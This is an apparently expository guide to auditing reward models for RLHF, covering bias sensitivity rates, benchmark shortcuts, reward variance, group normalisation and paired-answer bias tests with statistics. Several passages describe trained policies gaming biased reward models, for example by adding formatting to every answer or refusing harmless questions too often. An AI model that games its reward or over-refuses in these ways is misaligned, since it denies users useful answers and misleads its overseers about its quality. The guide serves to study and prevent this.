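They started with pairs that people had already ranked. For most style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as confident wording from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A stronger Gemini model then discarded pairs where the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

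$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{choices that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{choices that were right before the change}}$$

If a reward model judges 80 of 100 original pairs correctly and gets 16 of those 80 wrong after the rewriting, its rate is 20%. The rate excludes pairs that the model misjudged originally, so it mostly leaves out errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Nine of the benchmark's 12 biases apply to scalar reward models. The other three, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, require a judge that sees both answers together.

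Bias sensitivity is worth measuring separately from accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

The rate includes some close decisions that flip by chance, because rewriting an answer changes its score a little even if the reward model has no bias. For Skywork's V2 Llama model, 288 choices went from right to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to right. That difference narrowly misses statistical significance, so 11.4% overstates how much bias harms this model overall. An auditor should ask for both counts.

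The results for gender and race need even more caution. Zhou and colleagues added an opening such as "I am a woman" to the better answer only. Scalar reward models then often scored the worse answer higher, in up to 55% of cases for race. The researchers see this as evidence of discriminatory associations, but the models could also be lowering the score for any irrelevant opening sentence. Testing some other irrelevant sentence would help to distinguish these explanations.

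RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues introduced in the *HARVE* paper, contains 1,203 answer pairs. For 784 of them, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, such as fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from the original RewardBench, so they provide little independent evidence about a model with a published RewardBench score.

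Across eight reward models, average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model had at least one weak category. One of the worst was hedge stripping, where the flawed answer leaves out appropriate caveats. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the better answer in only 21.4% of those pairs, despite an overall score of 74.2%. Each professional category has only about 70 test pairs, so small differences between models are not informative. However, a result this far below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance.

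Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models that rank higher on benchmarks also have socially better preferences. They turned existing tests of safety, morality, ethical reasoning and social bias into preference pairs. Of the five models they studied closely, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest RewardBench score but did not come first in any of the three areas with agreed right answers. Eurus-RM-7B had the lowest RewardBench score but was the best at preferring actions that follow a social norm.

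Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the tests with right answers, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With 24 models, the negative correlation could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that higher-scoring models are more likely to favor gender stereotypes. But a high RewardBench rank isn't a reason to skip testing a model for gender bias.

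A single bias score can mislead in the same way as a single accuracy score. The leading models tended to prefer the less stereotyped sentence on race and religion, and the more stereotyped one on gender and professions. Averaging these opposite tendencies can give a score close to zero, which makes a biased model look neutral.

### When the benchmark rewards a shortcut

A reward model can also score well for the wrong reason. If correct answers in a benchmark tend to be shorter, a model that favours short answers will appear accurate.

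*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such patterns. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface features, such as "the answer has more than 300 words", writing each as a short piece of code. The researchers ran the code on all the answers, tested whether each feature was associated with being chosen or rejected, and kept the features that also passed on held-out data. They measured the strength of each association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association.

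| Domain | Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

In Focus, three in four answers are incorrect. Among answers over 300 words, the share was slightly higher, at 82%. The short answers differ more from the overall rate, since the odds ratio implies that only about 42% of them were incorrect. A reward model would therefore gain points in Focus for a bias towards brevity and lose them for a bias towards length, whether or not it could tell that an answer was off-topic. The developers created the off-topic answers by changing the prompt, and did not filter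 them afterwards.

In the Safety domain, 89% of answers with apologetic words were correct, compared with about 24% of the others, because each prompt has one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred a refusal could therefore get a nearly perfect score. Safety scores cannot show whether a model also prefers refusals to harmless questions.

RM-Bench can show whether a reward model favours refusals too much, because it scores prompts that deserve a refusal separately from those that deserve an answer. On its hard part, the smallest InternLM2 reward model was right 92.6% of the time when it should have favoured a refusal, but only 44.6% when it should have favoured an answer. A policy trained against that model might learn to refuse far too often.

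Ravuru and Srivastava found these patterns in the benchmark's data but did not test whether any reward model uses them. A model may not rely on every pattern in a dataset. In another of their experiments, they found ten such patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and one language model relied on nine of them while another relied on only six. Finding nothing in the precise-instructions domain also doesn't prove it has no shortcuts, since the search could only find features that fit into a short line of code.

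An auditor can easily check for a shortcut by scoring the benchmark's answers by length alone. If the shortest answer is correct far more than 25% of the time in Focus, a reward model could score well in that domain just by preferring short answers. The auditor can then recalculate the model's accuracy using only the prompts where the correct answer is not the shortest.

### Reading one model's profile

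Suppose a company wants to train an assistant that answers employees' questions about its policies. The answers should be accurate, short and in plain text. They should also keep important caveats and follow formatting instructions. The company is considering Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored above 92% on RewardBench and had the best average of the eight models on RewardHackBench.

| Requirement | Most relevant result | Reading |
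|---|---|---|
| Accurate facts | RewardBench 2, Factuality: 69.9% | Wrong on three prompts in ten |
| Following instructions | RewardBench 2, Precise instructions: 42.5% | Better than the 25% from guessing, but poor |
| Short, plain answers | RM-Bench hard part, chat: 32.6% | Usually prefers a fancier wrong answer |
| No credit for attractive formatting | JudgeBiasBench, formatting: 46.8% sensitivity | Formatting reverses almost half of its correct choices |
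| Keeping caveats | RewardHackBench, hedge stripping: 62.9% | Often prefers an answer without them |
| Answering harmless questions | RM-Bench hard part, harmless requests: 86.0% | Little sign of excessive refusal |

The model's RewardBench 2 average is 73.1, raised considerably by its scores on Safety (93.3) and Focus (96.2). An assistant for policy questions will receive few dangerous requests, and the Focus score may partly reflect a shortcut. Averaging only Factuality and Precise instructions, the two domains closest to the company's needs, gives 56.2. Choosing those two domains is a judgement, as is weighting all domains equally in the published average.

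The tests did not all use the same release. JudgeBiasBench ran v0.2, while the RewardBench 2 results give no version number. The small difference in training data between the releases is unlikely to explain weaknesses this large.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, with an average of 72.8, looks equivalent. It scores 4.4 points higher on Factuality and leads by three prompts on Precise instructions. By choosing it, the company would get a model that is less sensitive to formatting on JudgeBiasBench, at 35.2%, but more sensitive to length, at 38.2% against 22.2%.

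A program can check directly whether an answer follows a word limit or a formatting rule, so neither model should be used for this. The reward model can then compare the answers that pass. The company would still need to test the reward model's preference for formatting on real policy questions before using it for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained could learn to add headings and bullet points to everything.

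## Testing whether the reward model suits the policy to be trained

A reward model can do well on benchmarks and still produce a poor policy. Benchmarks test it on answers that other language models wrote, but during training it scores answers from one particular policy, and the goal is to make that policy good.

### How far accuracy predicts the result

The true quality of an answer can't be observed directly, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated it in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and optimised a policy against each model. They then used each reward model in turn as a stand-in for true preferences, and compared how much its scores improved for the other nine policies with how much they improved for the policy optimised against it.

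Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The researchers call the relationship weak, because policies trained against equally accurate reward models could perform very differently. The set-up also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because all ten reward models shared a base model with the policy and differed only in label noise, whereas the reward models on a team's shortlist differ in almost every respect.

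*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, used human voters instead. The team generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine popular reward models, they paired the model's top-ranked answer to each prompt with another of the 16. They then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models blind, casting 12,190 votes.

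The untrained Llama scored 1,178 points. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1,216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the untrained model. Four of the nine copies scored between 1,172 and 1,176, so voters detected no improvement from their training. The researchers had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so a team picking from the top of that leaderboard had a fair chance of getting no detectable improvement.

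Accuracy on earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of the final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the final scores slightly better than its average accuracy over categories, with a correlation of up to 0.80. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final scores, but the nine models all came from the top of one leaderboard, which leaves a narrow range of scores for measuring a correlation.

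With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many measures before picking the best. The same website supplied the votes for both the test and the outcome. DPO on a fixed batch of answers also can't show what happens when the policy keeps changing in response to the scores.

### Good at picking answers, bad at training

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, Malik and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on worked examples but not yet on preferences. For best-of-N, the model generated 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of skills including maths, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the team graded the highest-scoring answer to each question.

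The average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2. Scores in the Factuality domain were the most predictive overall, and Maths scores were especially informative about maths and coding. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, so a high correlation was easier to get than it would be among three or four good candidates. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

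The team ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 17 reward models they had trained themselves and the same starting policy. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on Tulu's preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu's prompts in the training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
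| The same, with preferences reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the quality of the trained policy. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest in the group. A benchmark can therefore rule out a terrible reward model, but it did not help to choose between models above a fairly low bar.

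The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers. They did worse in reinforcement learning than every matched model, and the one with the top benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap. RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations would have misled a team in the same way.

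The mismatched reward model led to a lower-scoring policy, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and diverged only in fine-tuning. In the cleanest comparison, which used reward models trained on the same data with the same settings, two built on Tulu led to policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3, and one built on Llama Instruct led to a policy scoring 56.4.

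The smaller drop with Skywork's data is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar prompts, but Tulu's preference data also contains answers written by the starting policy. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data may have done worse because they were not trained on such answers.

The best-of-16 test used answers from the same policy that PPO then trained, and the Llama-based reward models performed well on those answers. The problem probably arose as training changed the policy, although the two experiments also used different prompts. Either way, an auditor who tested the reward models on the starting policy's answers would have missed it.

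### Taking the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise teams to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint (the trained weights). A team would start from its own policy, or a closely related model, and train a reward model on the published preference data with the published settings.

Their results also suggest adapting the recipe. Two reward models were trained only on Skywork's data, as a team would do if it reused that data with its own base model, and they led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5. Adding Tulu's own preference pairs raised the score to about 60. A team that follows the advice should therefore add some pairs built from its own prompts, ideally with its own policy's answers.

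The advice cannot be followed when the recipe is secret, as it is for the data behind Skywork's second generation. It is also based on only one starting policy, which had 8 billion parameters. Every reward model in the PPO runs used the same tokeniser as the policy, because mixing tokenisers is complicated to implement, so the experiments did not cover pairings such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

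Other evidence suggests that a mismatch can be harmless, or at least tolerable. Amazon's recipe improved a GLM policy using a Qwen-based reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained six small policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models, two of them built on Gemma. All 24 combinations improved the policy, as scored by ArmoRM. The reward model built on Llama 3.2 did give the best results for three of the four Llama 3.2 policies, though one of those leads was within the noise. ArmoRM's scores are a less demanding test than the benchmarks Malik's team used, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

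### Separating the policy's own answers

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a slow teacher. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score for that prompt. If all the policy's answers get nearly the same score, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance:

$$\text{reward variance} = \text{average of } (r - \bar r)^2$$

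The variance is the average of (*r* − *r̄*)² over the answers that the policy would write to one prompt, where *r* is an answer's score and *r̄* is the mean score. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it does not indicate how large the variance is.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, each a quarter of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | True quality | Flat scorer | Spread-out scorer |
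|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

The policy's average true quality starts at 0.55. In this example, one training step multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*r* − *r̄*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With the flat scorer, the probability of A rises from 25% to 25.4%, and average quality rises to 0.553. With the spread-out scorer, A rises to 31.7% and B to 35.1%, and average quality rises to 0.629, about 26 times as much improvement even though this scorer is less accurate.

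With unlimited training, the flat scorer would produce the better policy, because it always leads to A while the spread-out scorer leads to B. But teams stop training early, and the usual penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. At a common penalty strength of 0.05, the best policy under the flat scorer has an average quality of 0.61, compared with 0.72 under the spread-out scorer.

Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, in an idealised form of training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the reward variance. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 1,000, so this minimum time would be ten times longer with the flat scorer.

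They also tested the idea with a flat scorer. They treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality and made the flat scorer by dividing those scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which keeps the answers to each prompt in the right order. A Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate scorer than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), one imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself.

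Reward variance is much less useful for ranking ordinary candidates. Its correlation with the true improvement after one epoch was 0.83 in that experiment, but between 0.26 and 0.41 in three variations with a smaller policy.

High variance can also do harm. Of the four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own answers. When the larger Pythia policy was trained with it, the reward it assigned rose by 0.58, about twice the rise with the reward model built on Llama 3.2, but true quality rose by 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the Llama-based model.

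Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. With one Gemma-based reward model, variance was 0.50 for a Llama policy that had only learnt from worked examples and 0.26 for Meta's fully trained version of the same size, plausibly because a fully trained policy writes answers of more even quality. Teams often start from a fully trained policy, so they can't rely on a variance that someone else measured.

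### Does normalising within a group solve this?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In the example, dividing by the standard deviation removes the flat scorer's handicap. Its scores for A, B, C and D become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, while the spread-out scorer's become 0.85, 1.13, −1.13 and −0.85. The updates are now about equally large, and the flat scorer's are slightly better because its ranking is right. The division would also cancel the flattening in the Pythia experiment, because it cancels any constant factor.

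GRPO largely avoids the problem of compressed scores if the reward model still ranks answers well. GRPO doesn't help when the scores are close because the reward model can't tell the answers apart. The small gaps are then mostly noise, perhaps from an irrelevant word or the batch size, and GRPO enlarges them until they count as much as real differences in quality. Rounding to bfloat16 can also remove small gaps altogether, and the policy then learns nothing from that group.

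The experiments don't settle how much this matters. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the public reward models but not with their flat scorer. On a small Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest true improvement. This fits the arithmetic, but the same reward model had also narrowly come first without group normalisation. In early tests, multiplying all rewards by a constant did not help, but unlike group normalisation, this leaves the flat prompts just as flat compared with the others.

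### A test on the policy's own answers

An auditor can measure accuracy, variance and ties on the same set of answers. Scoring the answers costs little, and most of the money goes to labelling them.

1. **Sample answers.** Draw about 500 prompts from the set planned for training and have the policy write ten answers to each, with the sampling settings that training will use. Razin and colleagues used these numbers. The prompts should be the real ones, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well as they reworded more of the test prompts.
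2. **Measure the spread.** Score all 5,000 answers, subtract the overall mean and divide by the overall standard deviation. Then calculate the variance within each prompt and average over prompts. The result is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.64 for the public reward models and was 0.11 for the flat scorer. The auditor should also list the flattest prompts, because an average can hide a large group with almost no spread.
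3. **Compare the spread with the noise.** If a different batch size moves the scores by as much as the typical gap between two answers, the gaps are meaningless.
4. **Count ties.** Record how many pairs tie, leaving them out of the accuracy figure, and how many prompts have ten equal scores.
5. **Label pairs.** Pick one random pair of answers from each of about 300 prompts, and ask people who can't see the scores which answer is better. Then calculate the reward model's accuracy on these pairs.

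With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about five points. That is enough to tell a good reward model from one that is close to guessing, but not to tell two good ones apart. A second person should label some of the pairs, because a reward model can't be expected to agree with people much more often than they agree with each other. For comparison, Athene-RM-70B, which trained the best policy in the Arena experiment, agreed with only 66.6% of the Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

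Some evidence suggests that testing a reward model on the policy's own answers adds little. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with the policy's, the correlation between accuracy and the result of reinforcement learning rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with the result of best-of-N fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably harms judgement of all answers alike. A third-party reward model may judge some models' answers well and others' badly. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on other models' answers, and it was right on 76% of pairs from those models but 59% of pairs from the policy. They found that reward models like this tended to train policies poorly and cause reward hacking.

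Random pairs may also miss the comparisons that matter most. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs that combined a very good answer with a middling one, presumably because training soon moves the policy towards high-scoring answers. An auditor could label an extra batch that pairs the reward model's top answer with one from the middle of its ranking. This batch needs its own accuracy figure because choosing pairs by score changes how hard they are.

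Accuracy and spread are most informative together:

| Accuracy on the policy's answers | Spread within prompts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Go on to a trial run |
| Good | Poor | Use it for best-of-N; for reinforcement learning, try GRPO if the gaps exceed the noise |
| Poor | Good | Don't train on it: the score may climb quickly without better answers |
| Poor | Poor | Look for another reward model |

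Best-of-N is less affected by scores that are close together because it uses only their order. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, however small the gaps between scores, as long as rounding doesn't turn them into ties.

A reward model that passes the checks above still needs a short training run before a long one, because the Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiments might well have passed them too. The team should judge the run on tests that the reward model does not score, and compare the result with a policy trained by DPO on similar preference data. DPO is a demanding baseline, since the best of the 17 PPO runs beat the DPO version of Tulu by only 0.4 points. If a borrowed reward model can't match DPO in the trial, reinforcement learning with it is probably not worth the extra cost and risk.

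## Measuring a bias with paired answers

A reward model can suit its policy in general and still give extra points for bullet points or a confident tone. To measure such a preference, an auditor scores many counterfactual pairs, each with one version that has the feature and one that lacks it. The average difference is the bias strength. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define it as:

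$$\text{bias strength} = \text{average of } \bigl(r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

If three pairs give differences of 1.2, −0.4 and 0.7, the bias strength is their mean, 0.5. Each reward model has its own scale, so 0.5 would be very large for ArmoRM but could be trivial for another model.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without the feature is easier than using paired answers, but can give the wrong result. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose that the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment but penalises typos will give the negative reviews a lower average score, so it will wrongly appear to penalise negativity. Collecting more reviews of the same kind won't help, because the typos and the negative sentiment will still occur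 together.

Reber and colleagues tried both methods on several leading reward models. The plain comparison showed much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the paired one, and smaller effects for sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore come from longer answers being better in other ways.

A plain comparison also needs enough natural examples of the feature. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers to Python questions, almost none ended with "Hope this helps!", so they could only test that phrase by adding it.

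### Making the pairs

The usual method is to have a language model rewrite real answers. Wang and colleagues told theirs to make only the edits the feature required, to keep the length and tone about the same, and to leave any mistakes in place. For tests of formatting, they also told it to preserve the facts and all other formatting.

The instruction used to write the second answer in a pair effectively defines the feature being measured. "Make this longer" could produce repetition or useful new information, and a reward model should probably treat those differently. To measure a preference for padding, an auditor has to request extra words that add no information.

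Each rewriting model has its own habits, so Wang and colleagues used three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An effect that appears with only one of them probably comes from that model's style. They also ran four checks on the pairs:

- **Is the feature there?** For 16 of 17 features, a language model found the feature in at least 91% of the rewrites. The exception was a preference for long, dense bullet points, which appeared in 77% of the rewrites but also in 30% of the originals. A real preference for them would come out at about half its true size.
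- **Did anything else change?** A language model graded the pairs from 1 to 10 for unnecessary edits, and most got a 9 or 10.
- **Can an outsider name the feature?** Another model looked at pairs without being told what they were testing, and it usually described the right feature.
- **Do the rewriting models agree?** Their score differences for the same answer were positively correlated.

One weakness of these checks is that GPT-5 mini graded the first two and also wrote a third of the rewrites. A language model may also overlook small edits that the reward model responds to. A person should therefore read a few dozen pairs for each feature.

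### Rewriting both versions

Comparing an original answer with a rewrite measures the effect of the feature plus the effect of anything else the rewrite changed. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. A language model removes the feature and then puts it back, and they compare the two rewrites because both include the kinds of incidental changes that rewriting introduces.

They tested this with a feature that should make no difference to the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One review came out like this:

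| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the number of added typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

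The correction makes less difference in other cases. When the same team measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, one rewrite and two rewrites both gave an estimate near zero. But the second rewrite is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so rewriting 400 short answers twice would cost about a dollar. The second rewrite also provides a check, because any average difference between the originals and the twice-rewritten versions must come from the rewriting.

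Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are about the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Length can easily break the first condition. If the language model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the two rewrites differ in content as well as length, and the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference in content.

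Wang and colleagues skipped the second rewrite to save money and used the original as the version without the feature. Using three rewriting models and telling them to leave mistakes alone should limit the effect of unintended edits, though all three may tend to tidy up the text.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor makes 400 pairs of answers, each from a different prompt, to test whether the reward model prefers headings. The average difference in score is 0.30 in favour of headings, and the standard deviation of the differences is 2.0.

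| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 / √400 | 0.10 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Effect size | 0.30 / 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Implied preference | 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.30) | 57% |

The standard error is the typical distance between the average from 400 pairs and the average from an unlimited number of pairs. The confidence interval excludes zero, so the preference is probably not due to chance.

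The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It has no units, so effect sizes can be compared across reward models with different scales. An effect size of 0.15 is small by the usual conventions. If the differences follow a bell curve, the version with headings scores higher in about 56% of pairs.

The implied preference is the Bradley–Terry probability for a pair with the average difference. Averaging the probabilities over all pairs would give a slightly lower figure, about 55%, because the formula flattens out for large differences.

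Even a small preference for headings can affect training, because headings are easy to add and a policy trained by reinforcement learning could gain the extra 0.30 on almost every answer.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had instead taken about 133 answers and had three models rewrite each one, the three differences for one answer would tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 400 pairs would contain as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 0.14, and the interval would widen to between 0.02 and 0.58. The simplest solution is to average the three differences for each answer and count each answer once.

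### Testing 20 features at once

An audit normally tests many features. If a reward model had no preference about any of 20 features, and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

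In the example, the verdict on headings then depends on what the auditor was looking for:

| Test | p-value | Multiplied by 20 | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: are headings rewarded? | 0.0014 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Two-sided: do headings change the score in either direction? | 0.0029 | 0.057 | No |

The one-sided test is valid only if the auditor chose the direction before seeing the scores. Choosing it afterwards to match the result doubles the rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues used one-sided tests because they were looking only for features that raise the reward model's scores. For a feature like length, where a team might object to a bias in either direction, the two-sided test is appropriate.

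The best estimate is still 0.30, and the "No" is not evidence that the reward model is neutral, because the audit was too small. With 400 pairs, an effect of this size would pass the corrected two-sided test only about half the time. The auditor would need about 660 pairs to detect it 80% of the time, or 350 if headings were the only feature tested.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. The two-sided result for headings would fail if it were the only strong result, but would pass if another feature had a smaller p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an audit that produces a shortlist for closer study. Bonferroni is better if a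 single finding could lead a team to reject the model.

### Asking people about the same pairs

A reward model's preference for a feature is a bias only if users don't want that feature rewarded. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a preference as a bias only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the version without the feature in most pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people instead. For each of five features, they made pairs by rewriting twice and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs.

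Two percentages measure the bias. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and it should be close to the share in which people prefer that version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. An auditor needs both because a reward model could favor the feature about as often as people do while disagreeing with them about which answers it improves.

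The human votes can completely change the conclusion about whether a reward model is biased. The four reward models in the study strongly favoured lists, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people mostly preferred the lists too. With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error on a miscalibration rate of 40% is about ten percentage points, so this comparison can detect large problems but can't rank similar models.

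Another variant tests whether a feature is strong enough to change which answer the reward model prefers. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the chosen answer in a plainer style, then records how much the gap between the two scores changes and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. The method ignores whether the gap grows or shrinks, so random noise also counts as sensitivity. As with the bias sensitivity rate, an auditor should count only pairs that the reward model originally judged correctly.

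### Reward Auditor, step by step

Reward Auditor, the statistical test by Zang and colleagues, checks for a different problem, in which the reward model becomes less confident in the better answer when the prompt or both answers change.

1. **Measure confidence.** For each preference pair, calculate the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct choice. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give 0.82.
2. **Alter the pair and measure again.** Suppose that typos in the prompt shrink the gap between the scores from 1.5 to 0.9. Confidence falls to 0.71. Accuracy would miss this, because the right answer still wins.
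3. **Subtract.** The drop for this pair is 0.11. Do the same for every pair, then divide the average drop by its standard error to get a test statistic.
4. **Test for chance.** If the alteration had no effect, "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, and every drop could just as easily have been a rise. A program therefore flips the signs of the drops at random, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of repeats and *c* is how many gave a statistic at least as large as the real one.
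5. **Check the size.** Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. The model fails only if the p-value is low enough and this effect size is above a margin chosen by the user.
6. **Correct for multiple tests.** Apply a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is more lenient towards whichever group of alterations, to prompts or to answers, seems to contain more real effects.

The sign-flipping in step 4 works even when the drops don't follow a bell curve, which was often the case for most of the models tested. The margin in step 5 keeps a trivial drop from counting as a failure just because the sample is huge. An auditor should set the margin before running the test, clearly above the noise from things like batch size.

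Reward Auditor can't replace measuring how strong a bias is. A reward model that added three points to every answer with headings would pass, because both answers would get the bonus and the gap between them would stay the same. The test can also miss changes when the gaps are very large. Skywork's 8B model separates the two answers in its apple problem by almost 23 points, and that gap could shrink by ten points with no visible fall in confidence.

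### The audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 models using ten alterations, mainly on the chat questions from RM-Bench. Five alterations changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link. The other five changed the answer by swapping in synonyms, expanding the text, adding structure, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it.

The paper reports that 21 of the 26 models (80.7%) failed to stay reliable across all the alterations, but its results table shows significant drops for 22. Fifteen models had drops for both prompt and answer changes, and seven only for answer changes. Translation reduced confidence in all 22, and synonyms in 20. Failures were much rarer on maths and programming questions.

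Some of these drops may be reasonable. A translated answer to an English question is a poor answer, and a reward model may not need to distinguish as well between two such answers. The alterations also changed content as well as style. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer correctly says that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the expanded version says Wednesday. In another, the synonym version of a text about a Danish dish corrects "roast beef" to pork. Without checks like those described above, an auditor can't tell how many of the failures come from faulty rewrites.

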